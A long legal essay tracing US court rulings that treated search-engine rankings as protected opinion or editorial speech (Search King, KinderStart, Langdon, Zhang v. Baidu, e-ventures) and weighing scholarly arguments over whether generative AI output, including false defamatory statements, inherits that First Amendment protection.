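# Search rankings as protected editorial speech, and whether AI output inherits the protection

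## The first rulings: Search King v. Google (2003) and Langdon v. Google (2007)

Several US courts have treated search results as speech that the First Amendment protects. This position rests largely on four trial-court rulings between 2003 and 2017, in lawsuits by people and companies who objected to how Google or a rival had listed, ranked, advertised or removed their websites. The first judge called a ranking an opinion, and later judges compared the search engine to a newspaper editor. Scholars now make similar arguments for AI output, meaning the text, images or sound that a generative model produces in response to a prompt. How far the reasoning applies to AI depends on what the search cases decided, and the earliest ones decided less than their reputation suggests.

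The First Amendment forbids the government, but not private companies, to abridge freedom of speech or of the press, so a website owner cannot claim that Google violated his free-speech rights by hiding his site. But Google can raise the First Amendment as a defence when a private party sues it, because a court is part of the government. If a court makes a company pay for what it published, or orders it to publish something else, the state is punishing or compelling speech. The Supreme Court settled that point in a libel case, New York Times v. Sullivan, in 1964.

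Two other Supreme Court decisions protect the selection of other people's words. In Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates attacked by a newspaper the right to reply in its pages. In Hurley (1995), it let the organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade turn away a gay, lesbian and bisexual group that wanted to march under its own banner. The Court treated the choice of who marched as the organisers' own speech, even though they had not created most of the parade's content.

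This protection is seldom absolute. A law that targets speech for its content usually faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn to do so. A law that burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content faces intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important interest without burdening speech substantially more than that interest requires. Neither the Search King court nor the Langdon court reached the question of which test applied. Both were federal trial courts, whose decisions bind the parties but not other judges.

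### Search King loses its score

Google built its early reputation on PageRank, a formula that scores web pages by the links to them. In *The Google Dilemma*, the law professor James Grimmelmann (2008) compares it to an election in which each link to a page is a vote for it, and votes from pages that have many votes themselves count more. Google converted the result to a score from 0 to 10, which anyone who installed its browser toolbar could see. The score affected ranking, the order in which Google lists pages in answer to a query, but other factors did too. Search Engine Watch, in *KinderStart Becomes KinderStopped In Ranking Lawsuit Against Google*, gave the example of a search for "cars" in which a page scoring 5 appeared above pages with higher scores.

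Search King, a web-hosting company in Oklahoma City, ran the PR Ad Network, which placed clients' advertisements on other people's sites with high PageRank scores. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the network used PageRank to gauge what a site was worth to advertisers and charged accordingly, in competition with Google's own advertising business. The advertisements carried links, and a link from a highly scored site raises the score of the site it points to. Clients were therefore buying higher scores, whether or not they thought of it that way. Grimmelmann adds that some observers accused Search King of running a "link farm", in which unrelated clients (a florist and a used-car dealer, say) link to one another to inflate their scores.

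In 2002 Google's score for Search King's own site fell from 8 to 4, and its score for the ad network fell from 2 to 0, according to Washington Monthly's *Are Google's Page Ranks Fair?*. *Search Engine Marketer, Ad Network Sues Google* reports that the network was three months old when Search King went to court. Search King sued for tortious interference with contractual relations, which means deliberately and improperly damaging someone's contracts with others. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order restoring its scores while the case went on. Google put the score back in November 2002, but Search King continued the suit "as a matter of principle". Judge Vicki Miles-LaGrange refused the injunction on 13 January 2003 and dismissed the suit on 27 May.

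### An opinion that nobody can disprove

Google argued in its defence that a PageRank is "simply Google's view or opinion" of a site's importance, as quoted by the legal news service Out-Law. The judge accepted this argument.

She began from the rule in defamation law that the Constitution fully protects a statement of opinion unless it implies a factual claim that someone could prove false. Her nearest precedent was a 1999 decision of the federal appeals court above her, which had thrown out a Colorado school district's suit against the rating agency Moody's over a negative assessment of its bonds. According to the extracts in the lawyer Martin Samson's *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*, she treated a PageRank as a statement about a website's significance in relation to a search query. Other search engines use different methods to measure significance and produce different results.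 No true value exists to check them against, so there was "no conceivable way to prove" a given score false, as quoted in the Google Copyright blog's *Another Google Lawsuit Over PageRank* (2006). The score was therefore protected opinion, which cannot be the wrongful act that an interference claim requires, so the claim failed.

Google had conceded that it deliberately lowered the score below what its ordinary formula would have produced. The judge thought this might raise questions about the "truth" of the PageRank system, and she allowed that one could argue Google had acted "maliciously and wrongfully". Neither point changed the outcome, because she considered this kind of statement protected whatever Google's motive. She added that Search King had knowingly built a business on a number it did not control, and that its losses were too speculative to justify an injunction.

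The argument works for a score because no fact about the importance of a florist's website can prove a score of 4 wrong. Court records, however, can show whether the florist went to prison for fraud. A program that composes sentences will sometimes make factual claims of that kind, and the reasoning in Search King does not protect them.

The judge's account of PageRank was also muddled. She described it as a measure of how well a page matches a query, partly derived from comparing text. That is a fair description of search ranking but not of PageRank, which is a score based on links. Webmasters noticed the mistake two weeks after the order refusing the injunction, in a forum thread that Brett_Tabke opened in January 2003, *LawMeme Publishes Court Ruling in Search King vs Google*. One contributor thought it was harmless because the score goes into the ranking anyway. That seems right about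 the result, since if a score of general importance is a matter of opinion, an ordering by relevance probably is too. But the first ruling on search rankings was about the PageRank score shown in a toolbar, and it covered rankings partly because the judge confused the two.

### Whose opinion, and how objective?

*No Injunction for SearchKing*, a post of 27 January 2003 on Princeton's CITP blog, raised a better objection. It argued that it was odd to call the scores opinions when a computer generates them automatically. The scores need not reflect any person's judgment, it said, except in the "metaphysical sense" that the formula distils the judgment of everyone who writes web pages. Grimmelmann answers that programmers chose what the formula would reward and could have chosen otherwise, so the line between automatic results and subjective preferences "doesn't really hold up". Eugene Volokh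 and Donald Falk make a similar argument in *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* (2012), a paper that Google commissioned. They argue that engineers made an editorial judgment when they decided that inbound links were a sound measure of a site's value.

This is a good answer for a formula whose authors can say what it rewards and why. But the court hardly needed it in Search King, because the complaint was about a person's decision to lower a particular company's score. That decision was plainly a human opinion, and the judge wrote as if every PageRank were one.

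Search King's lawyer also pointed out that PageRank was patented and that its inventors had presented it as truly objective. In an online comment, he asked how someone could "invent" an opinion. This objection was weaker. The reply in the Princeton post was that somebody can reach an opinion by an objective procedure, and a contributor to the webmasters' thread noted that the patent covered the method of calculation while the First Amendment protected its result. The judge drew much the same distinction in May. The process might be objective, but the result was "fundamentally subjective in nature" because the score depended on which factors a search engine counts and how heavily it weighs them.

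Google's advertising was harder to explain away. Its technology page told the public that PageRank "performs an objective measurement of the importance of web pages", and that there was "no human involvement or manipulation of results". One contributor to the thread was untroubled, seeing marketing as separate from legal principle. Yet if Google tells users that a score is the untouched output of a formula when an employee has typed it in, it makes two statements, which the Search King judge never separated. That the site matters little is an opinion, but that the formula produced the score is a factual claim, which evidence could show to be false.

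Washington Monthly worried more about Google's power than about whether its rankings were true. It compared Google with telephone companies and railroads, which are common carriers and must serve all comers on equal terms, and with airline booking systems, which could not favour one airline over another. It questioned why Google should be free to mark down a company it disliked or competed with. The judge, however, wrote that Google "owes no duty to rank, or refrain from ranking" any website. The common-carrier argument has persisted, and an Ohio court rejected it for Google Search as recently as August 2025, as Eric Goldman's blog reported in *Google Search Isn't a "Common Carrier" (DUH)*.

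### KinderStart and the altered zero

A judge considered the claim about the formula three years later. KinderStart ran a directory and search engine for parents of young children. It alleged that in March 2005 its traffic fell by 70% or more and its income from Google's advertising programme fell by over 80%. Google's toolbar showed its PageRank as 0. KinderStart sued Google on nine grounds, including defamation. It argued that the zero was a false and damaging statement.

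In July 2006, in *Kinderstart.com, LLC v. Google, Inc* (2006), Judge Jeremy Fogel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed KinderStart's complaint but allowed the company to amend it and explained how it might do so. Google said its toolbar would show whether a site was "worth your time", which is plainly a judgment. Google also said the toolbar would show "how Google's algorithms assess the importance of the page", which a reasonable user might take as a factual report of the algorithm's output. If Google was changing that output by hand, Fogel wrote, such a statement "might be provably false".

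KinderStart amended its complaint to allege that a zero was mathematically impossible when the formula ran normally, and that Google had replaced computed values with ones chosen by people. It added that its own score had risen from 0 to 7 in April 2006 and returned to 0 in July. In March 2007, the same court dismissed the case for good in *KinderStart.com, LLC v. Google, Inc* (2007). The court reasoned that PageRank was "a creature of Google's invention", with no independent value for anyone to discover, and that Google could assign scores at random without any of them being "incorrect". Fogel also found no sign that Google had ever promised a score free of human intervention. Google's reference to objectivity in a 2004 filing for investors meant that nobody could pay for a better position.

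That last finding was partly a result of how KinderStart pleaded its case. Fogel noted that it had not alleged specific statements about the objectivity of the PageRank tool, beyond the toolbar's own description. The previous summer, Search Engine Watch had quoted the sentence on Google's technology page that called PageRank an objective measurement. A more careful complaint might have raised the question directly. Even then, KinderStart would have had to overcome a California privilege for information given without malice to someone who asked for it, which Fogel held applied to toolbar users.

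In KinderStart, Fogel decided the defamation claim on falsity and privilege under California law, and wrote that he need not address Google's First Amendment defence. He also marked both orders as not for citation. People nevertheless sometimes count the case among the rulings that give search results constitutional protection, as the Digital Media Law Project did when it named KinderStart and Langdon as the only two earlier federal decisions on the issue. The case does leave Fogel's 2006 observation that an altered score, passed off as an unaltered one, may be a false statement of fact. He later found that KinderStart had failed to show this, but he did not rule the theory out.

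### Langdon and the newspaper comparison

Google's lawyers had meanwhile begun to describe ranking as editing as well as opinion. In their May 2006 motion against KinderStart, which BetaNews quoted in *Google PageRank Lawsuit Dismissed a Second Time* (2007), they wrote that Google was "exercising its judgment and expressing its opinion" about websites. They then accused KinderStart of wanting judges to have the final say over an "editorial process". The motion treated opinion and editing as if they were one argument, but a court in Delaware adopted only the argument about editing.

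Christopher Langdon ran two websites, one accusing North Carolina officials of fraud and the other denouncing the Chinese government, and wanted to advertise them on search engines. By his account, Google rejected two advertisements about the state's attorney general, Roy Cooper, saying it did not accept text advocating against an individual, and gave no reason for rejecting one about China. Yahoo told him it took advertisements only for sites it hosted, and Microsoft never answered. He also alleged that Google had removed the North Carolina site from its results for Cooper's name and restored it after he sued. Langdon, who had no lawyer, asked the court, among other things, to make the companies place his advertisements prominently and rank his sites "honestly".

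On 20 February 2007, Judge Joseph Farnan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware dismissed nearly all of the claims in *Langdon v. Google, Inc.* Google and Microsoft had argued that the orders Langdon wanted would force them to speak, and Farnan noted that Langdon "did not respond to this issue". In a single paragraph, Farnan agreed with the companies. He reasoned that free speech includes deciding what not to say. He cited *Tornillo*, which forbids forcing newspapers to print replies, and two lower-court cases that let newspapers refuse advertisements. One of those newspapers was a university paper that had rejected roommate ads in which the advertisers said they were gay or lesbian. Farnan concluded that the orders would violate the companies' First Amendment rights.

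In Langdon, Farnan protected a choice about what to carry, whereas Search King had protected a statement about a website. He did not call a ranking an opinion or ask whether anyone could prove one false. He also did not mention Search King, as the law professor Eric Goldman observed in *Search Engines Defeat "Must-Carry" Lawsuit*. Tornillo protects a newspaper's refusal to run an advertisement even if the refusal expresses no view of the advertiser.

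The new theory gives search engines broader protection. It covers the decision to leave a site out, which is hard to describe as a statement, and it applies whether or not Google describes its methods accurately. But it gives less protection against libel claims. Under Tornillo, a court cannot dictate what a newspaper prints, but the newspaper can still be liable for libel in what it chooses to print. Langdon therefore offers little help to a company whose AI system writes a false and damaging sentence, unless the company can explain why it should have more protection than a newspaper.

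Farnan offered no such explanation. He cited newspaper cases without saying why a search engine should be treated as a newspaper. The dispute was mostly about paid advertisements, which newspapers also accept and refuse, so he may have thought the analogy too obvious to defend. It is less obvious for the automated ordering of billions of pages, and he did not discuss "honest" ranking separately.

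The constitutional paragraph was also only one of several grounds for the ruling. Farnan held that Section 230, a federal statute, independently shielded the companies' decisions to screen out material they found objectionable. He rejected Langdon's own free-speech claim because search engines are private businesses, and he dismissed as "frivolous" the idea that they had an innkeeper's common-law duty to serve everyone. Only a contract claim survived, because Langdon had attached a contract with Google to his complaint and Farnan declined to decide so early whether refusing the advertisements broke it. Whatever editorial freedom Google had, it did not defeat that claim at the outset. Goldman was certain that Google would eventually win on the contract claim too, and he expected Langdon's lack of a lawyer to limit the ruling's influence.

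The two rulings were influential anyway. Volokh and Falk cite Search King and Langdon together as holding that the First Amendment fully protects search results, including the choice of what to include. They describe Langdon as a refusal to make Google and Microsoft list the plaintiff's site prominently in their results. In Farnan's account, the demand for prominence concerned advertisements, which Volokh and Falk expressly leave out of their paper. Their reading of his principle is fair, since his reasons apply as easily to unpaid results as to paid ones. But citing the cases this way suggests more careful consideration than the two courts had given the question by 2012. Search King concerned a toolbar score that an employee had lowered by hand, and the court in Langdon ruled on an argument that nobody opposed. The judge in Zhang v. Baidu (2014) remarked on how sparse the analysis had been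 in both.

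## The editor comparison worked out: Zhang v. Baidu (2014) and e-ventures v. Google (2017)

By the time of Zhang, Google had paid for a much fuller argument, a 2012 paper by Volokh and Falk. Whitney (2018) points out in *Search Engines, Social Media, and the Editorial Analogy* that Google commissioned the paper while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether the company had abused its dominance of search. Competitors said Google was placing its own specialised results, such as local review pages, above those of companies like Yelp. Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, and Falk, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown, replied that even if this was true, the First Amendment gave Google the right to do it.

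Volokh and Falk compared a search engine to a newspaper choosing which wire stories to run on its front page and a guidebook choosing which restaurants to mention. Their closest comparison was with the Drudge Report, a news site consisting almost entirely of links to other people's stories. Matt Drudge could pick his links one at a time, but nobody can do that for billions of pages. They addressed this difference by arguing that engineers exercise editorial judgment when they choose what an algorithm ranks highly. They concluded that the results are the company's speech, much as a newspaper's contents are the speech of the corporation that employs its journalists.

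They also appealed to listeners' rights, meaning readers' interest in receiving speech. They argued that automation makes search results more useful to readers, so it is no reason to protect the results less. This argument takes up only a few sentences, but it depends less than their others on finding a human choice behind each result.

Volokh and Falk accepted that some information works more like a product than like speech. Courts have let people recover damages from the makers of faulty aeronautical charts, which one appeals court likened to compasses, but not from the publisher of an encyclopedia of mushrooms. Volokh and Falk argued that a pilot simply follows the chart, whereas people read search results at leisure and often with scepticism.

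The antitrust part of the paper mattered most to Google. The Supreme Court held in 1945 that antitrust law applies to the press, and in 1951 it let the government stop a newspaper from refusing advertisers who also bought time on a rival radio station. Volokh and Falk read both decisions as applying only to a publisher's business dealings. The newspaper had refused advertisers because they also dealt with the station, regardless of what their advertisements said. Ordering Google to rank Yelp in a particular place would instead dictate the content of Google's speech, and in their view no degree of market power could justify that.

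### Zhang v. Baidu

Zhang v. Baidu was the first case in which a court examined these arguments at length. Eight New York residents who wrote in favour of democracy in China sued Baidu, China's largest search engine, in May 2011, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Baidu's Political Censorship is Protected by First Amendment, but Raises Broader Issues*. They alleged that Baidu, at the Chinese government's behest, kept articles and videos about the Chinese democracy movement, including the Tiananmen Square protests, out of its US search results. Their own work appeared on Google and Bing but not on Baidu.

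The plaintiffs sought $16 million on eight claims: three under federal civil rights statutes, four under New York state and city laws against discrimination by businesses open to the public, and one under the equal-protection clause of the state constitution. On 27 March 2014 Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the whole suit, *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al* (2014). He ruled on the written pleadings alone and assumed that the allegations were true, so the court did not determine whether Baidu had blocked the plaintiffs' work.

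Baidu's lawyers had not cited Search King, Langdon or any of the scholarship, which Furman thought curious. He found the cases and scholarship himself, and relied heavily on Volokh and Falk.

Furman read Tornillo and Hurley, the newspaper and parade decisions, to mean that the government may not tell a private speaker what to include on matters of public concern, however good its intentions. The rule protects ordinary businesses as well as the press, and it applies even if the speaker has no clear message and did not create the material. Furman wrote that "there is a strong argument to be made" that the First Amendment shields search results from most, if not all, kinds of civil liability and regulation. He set out that argument over two pages, comparing search engines to newspapers, guidebooks and the Drudge Report. He added that the protection would cover facts as well as opinions, and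 that the use of algorithms would make no difference.

But Furman did not adopt it. He wrote that he "need not resolve the scholarly debate", because the First Amendment plainly protected Baidu from these particular claims. The plaintiffs were trying to punish Baidu for what he called "a conscious decision" to design algorithms that favoured some political expression over other expression on the same subjects. That is a much narrower holding, and readers have often missed the difference. The Digital Media Law Project reported that the court had "concluded" that search engines engage in fully protected expression when they order their results. Furman was quoting Volokh and Falk there, and he introduced their words with "one could forcefully argue".

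### Why the cable case did not help

The scholars on the other side relied on Turner v. FCC (1994), which concerned a federal law requiring cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. The Supreme Court agreed that a cable company speaks when it chooses its channels, but applied only intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to satisfy than strict scrutiny. *Federal Search Commission* (Pasquale and Bracha 2007) argued that the First Amendment likewise allows some regulation of how search engines manipulate their results. In a passage that Furman quotes, Pasquale and Bracha denied that a search engine publishes or edits the pages it helps people find. They also noted that search engines describe themselves as mere infrastructure whenever someone complains about a site they list.

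Search companies seem to present themselves as editors when accused of bias and as conduits when accused of spreading libel, but they can claim Section 230's protection without denying that they edit. The law protects services that screen out objectionable material as well as those that pass everything on.

Turner applied an easier test partly because cable companies were largely conduits, transmitting other people's programmes unedited. Volokh and Falk answered that search users, by contrast, assume the engine judged each link worth showing, because they came to it to narrow down billions of pages. Furman cited them and Stuart Benjamin, a law professor at Duke, for the view that a neutral search engine may not be possible. He left the general question open, because the plaintiffs accused Baidu of censorship and so could not also say that it passes everything along.

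The Court had also worried that a cable company could silence a broadcaster by dropping its channel, because most homes had only one cable provider. Furman replied that Baidu could not keep anybody's writing off the internet, and that a dissatisfied user could reach Google or Bing with a click. The plaintiffs had said in their complaint that their work was easy to find there. This is a good answer for writers who want to publish, but a weaker one for readers, who have no reason to look elsewhere if they do not know that Baidu has left something out. The Digital Media Law Project welcomed the ruling but worried that blocking by search engines could make some speech nearly impossible to find without a direct link.

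The cable law had applied regardless of what the cable companies chose to show, which Furman called the "final nail in the coffin". The Zhang plaintiffs, by contrast, wanted a court to penalise Baidu because of the political content it left out.

Furman quickly rejected the plaintiffs' remaining arguments. Baidu's profit motive did not turn its results into advertising, any more than a newspaper's profit motive turns its articles into advertising. He addressed the claim that Baidu was acting for the Chinese government in a footnote, where he said that Baidu's reasons for excluding the material had no bearing on its rights. Whitney's complaint that the court ignored this claim is therefore wrong, though one can fairly object that a footnote is not much for the most troubling allegation in the case.

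In footnotes, Furman left open two other questions that matter more for later cases. The first is whether laws of general applicability, such as antitrust law, can apply to search engines without raising a First Amendment problem. He cited Benjamin on one side and Volokh and Falk on the other. The second is whether a search engine could be liable for false statements about its methods or results. He pointed to a 2012 Connecticut ruling that let the state sue the rating agency Moody's over how it described its business, even if the ratings themselves were protected.

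It is unclear how far the question about general laws remains open. New York's discrimination laws are general laws too, and they did not save the plaintiffs, just as a similar Massachusetts law had not helped the marchers in Hurley. Furman relied on the fact that the plaintiffs' claim depended on which political views Baidu had left out. A competitor might say that it objects to the harm to competition, regardless of the views anyone expresses. Volokh and Falk would answer that an order to move a link still changes what Google says.

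### An index or an adviser

Furman had mainly contrasted the editor theory with the view of scholars who relied on Turner and saw search engines as conduits. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, had instead proposed in *Machine Speech* (2013) that a search engine is a tool. He argued that courts already withhold First Amendment protection from communications that mainly perform a task, even if they rarely say so. A will could be called a ranking of the testator's relatives, and a car alarm an opinion that someone is stealing the car, but neither is protected speech. Wu therefore considered it "hopelessly overbroad" to call a PageRank an opinion, as the Search King judge had done.

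Wu thought a newspaper is a speaker because it knowingly selects its articles and adopts them as its own, a point he believed Volokh and Falk had missed. People talk about what the Washington Post said yesterday, but nobody who finds a website through Google remarks on what Google said about the topic. He saw Google's main search as a very powerful index, meant to find what users want rather than to persuade them.

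In *Algorithms and Speech* (2013), Benjamin took the other side, though less enthusiastically than Volokh and Falk. As Wu quotes him, he asked whether a speaker chooses to send a message that a listener can recognise. Google's results pass this test because they convey which pages Google considers useful. Wu replied that the designers of his coffeemaker also hoped to convey quality and usefulness.

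The coffeemaker example shows that "sending a message" cannot be the whole test. But Wu's own test is hard to reconcile with Hurley, where the Supreme Court protected parade organisers who admitted nearly everyone and had no particular message. It would also have done little for the plaintiffs in Zhang, because if Baidu deliberately removed one side of a political argument, it was doing more than finding what the user wanted. Wu's theory fits best where no one at the company cares which site ranks first.

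Wu made an exception, which later became important, for content that a company itself produces and endorses. He accepted that such content will sometimes be protected speech, and by 2013 Google and Bing were showing more of their own content alongside their links. On his account, a search engine has a better claim to protection for sentences it writes and stands behind than for its ordering of other people's pages.

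Grimmelmann's *Speech Engines* (2014) objects that the conduit and editor theories both treat users as a passive audience. He preferred to call the search engine an adviser, which helps people with their own varied purposes. In *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014), a post on his blog The Laboratorium, he concluded that disagreement over which results are right does not justify regulation, but that the law may prevent dishonesty. Volokh and Falk had used readers' interests only to protect the search engine, whereas Grimmelmann's theory also gives readers grounds for complaint against it.

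This seems the most useful of the rival theories, partly because it fits a question Furman had left open. Under this theory, a Baidu user who searched for Tiananmen and received what looked like Baidu's honest best effort might have a complaint. But the Zhang plaintiffs sued as authors Baidu had excluded, not as users it had misled.

### e-ventures v. Google

In November 2014 a San Francisco judge relied on the First Amendment to dismiss a suit over the low ranking of the website CoastNews (ABA Journal, *Google wins SLAPP motion, has constitutional right to list search results*). A more difficult case began the same month in Florida, brought by e-ventures Worldwide, an online publisher that made most of its money from search engine optimisation, which means raising websites in Google's unpaid results. That September, Google had removed 231 of the company's sites as "pure spam", and the number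 eventually reached 365. The company said Google's real motive was commercial, because a business that climbs the unpaid results has less reason to buy ads from Google.

e-ventures also collected statements from Google's website, among them that it was Google's policy "not to censor search results". It argued that these were deceptive, because Google had removed whole sites for reasons that its published removal policies did not mention.

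In May 2016, Judge John Steele of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *e-ventures Worldwide, LLC v. Google, Inc.* go ahead. He had "little quarrel" with the earlier cases and agreed that rankings are opinions. But e-ventures complained that Google, by removing its sites, had falsely told the public that they had broken Google's policies, and a court can determine whether they had. Steele also held that a removal for anti-competitive reasons, as e-ventures alleged, might not count as an editorial judgment. He dismissed only the defamation claim, because e-ventures had not properly alleged that Google was at fault.

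Garza (2016), in *Side-stepping the Issue*, a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, attributed the result to clever wording by the plaintiff's lawyer. This is partly right, because Google had made no public announcement and e-ventures had to argue that omitting its sites from a list was a false statement. But the distinction between opinion and fact was hardly a trick, since Judge Fogel had already drawn it in KinderStart, where he separated an opinion about a site from a factual claim about how Google arrived at its score.

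The evidence turned out to favor Google. Judge Paul Magnuson took over *e-ventures Worldwide, LLC v. Google, Inc.* (2017) in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida and ended the case on 8 February 2017. A Google analyst had begun investigating in August 2014, after finding that one of e-ventures' sites sent people to a malicious spam network. By Google's account, he looked at more than 350 sites and documented the violations. e-ventures' own consultant had called its sites "way out of bounds", and the company admitted that one site alone contained 18,000 articles copied from elsewhere, along with 46,000 press releases.

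The timing still looked odd. In August Google had only demoted some of the sites. In September it received an anonymous email with e-ventures' customer list attached, reopened the investigation almost immediately, and removed everything.

That was enough to defeat Google's defence under Section 230. The statute protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith, and Magnuson thought a jury could doubt Google's good faith. Google also relied on another part of the statute, which bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of someone else's content and has no good-faith condition. Magnuson answered that if that provision covered every removal, the good-faith condition would be pointless. Goldman disagreed in *First Amendment Protects Google's De-Indexing of "Pure Spam" Websites*, arguing that the condition would still matter when a plaintiff sues over the removal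 of a third party's content. He considered Google's victory inevitable and regretted only the time and money it took.

Google won on the First Amendment instead. Magnuson reasoned that removing the sites was not a false statement, since Google had announced nothing, and that even an announcement that they broke its guidelines would have been true. More fundamentally, he held that ranking and removing sites are "the same as decisions by a newspaper editor", which the First Amendment protects whether they are fair or unfair, selfish or altruistic. The doubt about Google's motive, which had kept it from winning under the statute, therefore did not matter. Magnuson did not discuss Steele's suggestion that an anti-competitive motive might defeat the editorial defence.

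Magnuson relied mainly on Zhang and overstated its breadth. He quoted Furman as saying that the First Amendment protects search results as speech, but those words come from the sentence in which Furman posed the question. Furman answered that it does, "at least in the circumstances presented here". Magnuson then applied the principle to unfair competition and deceptive practices, two areas of general law, without mentioning that Furman had set aside the question of such laws. He also did not examine the statements on Google's website individually, although Furman had left open whether a search engine can be liable for misdescribing its methods. Whitney finds the result hard to reconcile with laws against deceptive advertising, which routinely restrict speech.

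Her criticism of the reasoning seems right, even if the evidence supported the outcome. Google could have defeated the claim that it had misdescribed e-ventures by showing that the sites were spam. Magnuson found that they were, but he did not rest his decision on that finding alone.

He also took Google's silence to mean that it had told no lie, and that reasoning is open to question. Benjamin, who generally favours protecting algorithmic decisions, named two areas where courts might want to limit protection, one of which is editorial choices that are neither obvious nor communicated to the reader. Newspaper readers can see what is on the front page, but people searching Google in October 2014 had no way to see that hundreds of sites were missing.

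### What the plaintiffs complained about

In all four cases the plaintiff objected to a decision that people at the company had made. Google admitted lowering Search King's score on purpose. Langdon complained about refused advertisements and his site's disappearance from the results for one politician's name. The plaintiffs suing Baidu alleged that it had designed its algorithms to exclude a political subject. An analyst reviewed e-ventures' sites before Google removed them.

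On facts like these, a judge can find an editorial judgment without examining the algorithm, because the complaint already describes one. The academic case for regulation had relied on similar facts. Goldman complained in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines* that Pasquale and Bracha focused mainly on intentional, manual suppression of particular sites. Volokh and Falk made a broader claim, that even a routine search result reflects its engineers' judgment. Furman repeated this claim as part of the argument he did not adopt, but the plaintiffs in all four cases were challenging results that someone at the company had chosen.

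## The argument that AI output is protected speech, and the objections

When a chatbot answers a question, usually nobody at the company has made the kind of decision that the plaintiffs challenged in the search cases, and nobody reads the answer before the user does. Lawyers who think the First Amendment still protects AI output have therefore relied on a different argument. The short article that set out this argument cites none of the four search rulings.

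The article belongs to a symposium that Volokh organised. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he asked ChatGPT some questions about people in the news in March 2023. It produced a false statement that a public figure, whom he calls R.R., had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and supported it with an invented Reuters quotation. Volokh began to wonder about the legal consequences and gathered legal experts to discuss AI and free speech. The Journal of Free Speech Law published their papers that year.

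### Creators, readers and writers

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson accept that a program has no rights of its own, but they argue that restricting its output might violate the rights of the model's creators, the users who read its answers, and the users who write with its help.

Their argument about creators is the same one made earlier about search engines. They say a model's output is indirectly the company's attempt to give reliable answers, much as a newspaper is its publisher's attempt at reliable reporting. The company chooses what text to train the model on and then adjusts its behaviour using human feedback. They argue that it should not matter that the company does this with algorithms and data instead of by hiring reporters. The footnote to the newspaper comparison cites the paper that Volokh and Falk wrote for Google, and that citation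 is the article's only connection to the law of search.

Volokh and colleagues then raise doubts about their own argument. A company's hiring and budgeting decisions also influence what it publishes, and the First Amendment can hardly protect all of those decisions. Employees have neither written nor seen most of what a model generates. The law professor Dan Burk compares AI text to patterns in clouds or the sound in a seashell, where people find a meaning that nobody put there. Volokh and colleagues think this comparison goes too far, because developers build models to produce text that people understand, and train them to favour some kinds of content over others. But they concede that the question of creators' rights "may thus be hard", and say courts may never need to answer it.

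"Freedom of Speech and AI Output" treats readers' interest in receiving speech as the strongest of its three arguments for protection. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people confirm to the post office that they wanted to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the recipients, not those of the foreign government sending the mail. Similarly, a ban on Machiavelli's works would violate the rights of living readers, even though dead authors may have no constitutional rights. The paper gives the example of a state law restricting AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion. Such a law would keep readers from arguments they might find persuasive, and it would harm them equally whether a person or an AI had composed those arguments.

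The third argument is that restricting AI would restrict its users' own speech. People edit and publish AI drafts, and they use AI research in their own writing. Federal appeals courts have recognised a right to film the police in public, because the recording helps people speak about what they saw. A ban on cameras would restrict speech even though a camera does not speak, and on this argument, so would a ban on AI writing tools.

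Neither argument about users requires finding a person who meant a particular answer. Readers' interests were a minor point in Volokh's 2012 paper with Falk, but in 2023 he put them first. Other defenders have done the same. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, describes one side of the debate as holding that users' rights protect AI output "at the very least". This is a sensible retreat, but it makes the search cases much less useful, because they support only the argument about creators, which Volokh and his co-authors trust least.

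### Protected speakers can still commit libel

These arguments would not give AI companies immunity when a model falsely accuses someone of a crime. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a draft excerpt from his symposium paper published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh wrote that the First Amendment should protect AI output as much as it protects the New York Times, which can still lose a libel suit. A company will rarely know in advance that its model will defame someone. But if someone the model has defamed, such as R.R., tells the company that the quotations do not exist, and the company then takes no reasonable steps to block the false statement, Volokh would hold it liable for a knowing or reckless falsehood.

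*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) also rejects blanket immunity, though it predicts that plaintiffs will struggle. In its example, a user asks what crimes an imaginary man called Brian Lee has committed, and the model invents a robbery. That is a false factual assertion, whereas a story the user requested about a robber called Brian Lee would be fiction. Even in the first case, a public figure must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A company's general awareness that its model makes things up may not be enough. The paper concedes that nobody may be liable for some harmful statements.

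### The rights of the audience

In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) also starts from the point that AI has no more rights than a toaster. He adds that speech the First Amendment doesn't protect when it comes from a person, such as libel or false advertising, is equally unprotected when it comes from a machine. But he calls it "an abhorrent conclusion" that government may regulate AI speech however it likes because AI has no rights. He imagines, for example, a law that forbids AI to say anything negative about the president but allows praise.

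Sunstein considers three ways to avoid it. The first is to say that the First Amendment forbids the government to favour one viewpoint over another, even if nobody's rights are violated. He rejects this because a law violates the First Amendment only if it violates somebody's rights. The second is to rely on the rights of the people behind the AI. He thinks this often works, but less well as the system becomes more autonomous. For example, restricting the speech of Frankenstein's monster would probably not violate Dr Frankenstein's rights. The third, which he regards as decisive, is to rely on the rights of readers and listeners. He mentions the search engine argument only in a footnote, where he describes Volokh and Falk's paper as "brief-like".

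Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, makes a more combative version of the argument in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), responding to a judge who had declined to accept that a chatbot's words were speech. He tells his readers that attacks on AI speech are attacks on them, because such attacks assume that citizens cannot weigh dangerous ideas for themselves. This argument does not depend on AI companies having speech rights, so he invites readers who dislike the companies to set those rights aside. But he thinks the companies do have them, because they select training data, set goals for the model's behaviour and build filters. He says the principle that protects the editing of newspapers and parades "extends neatly to AI". "Neatly" is too strong, given how many doubts Volokh and his co-authors had about the same step.

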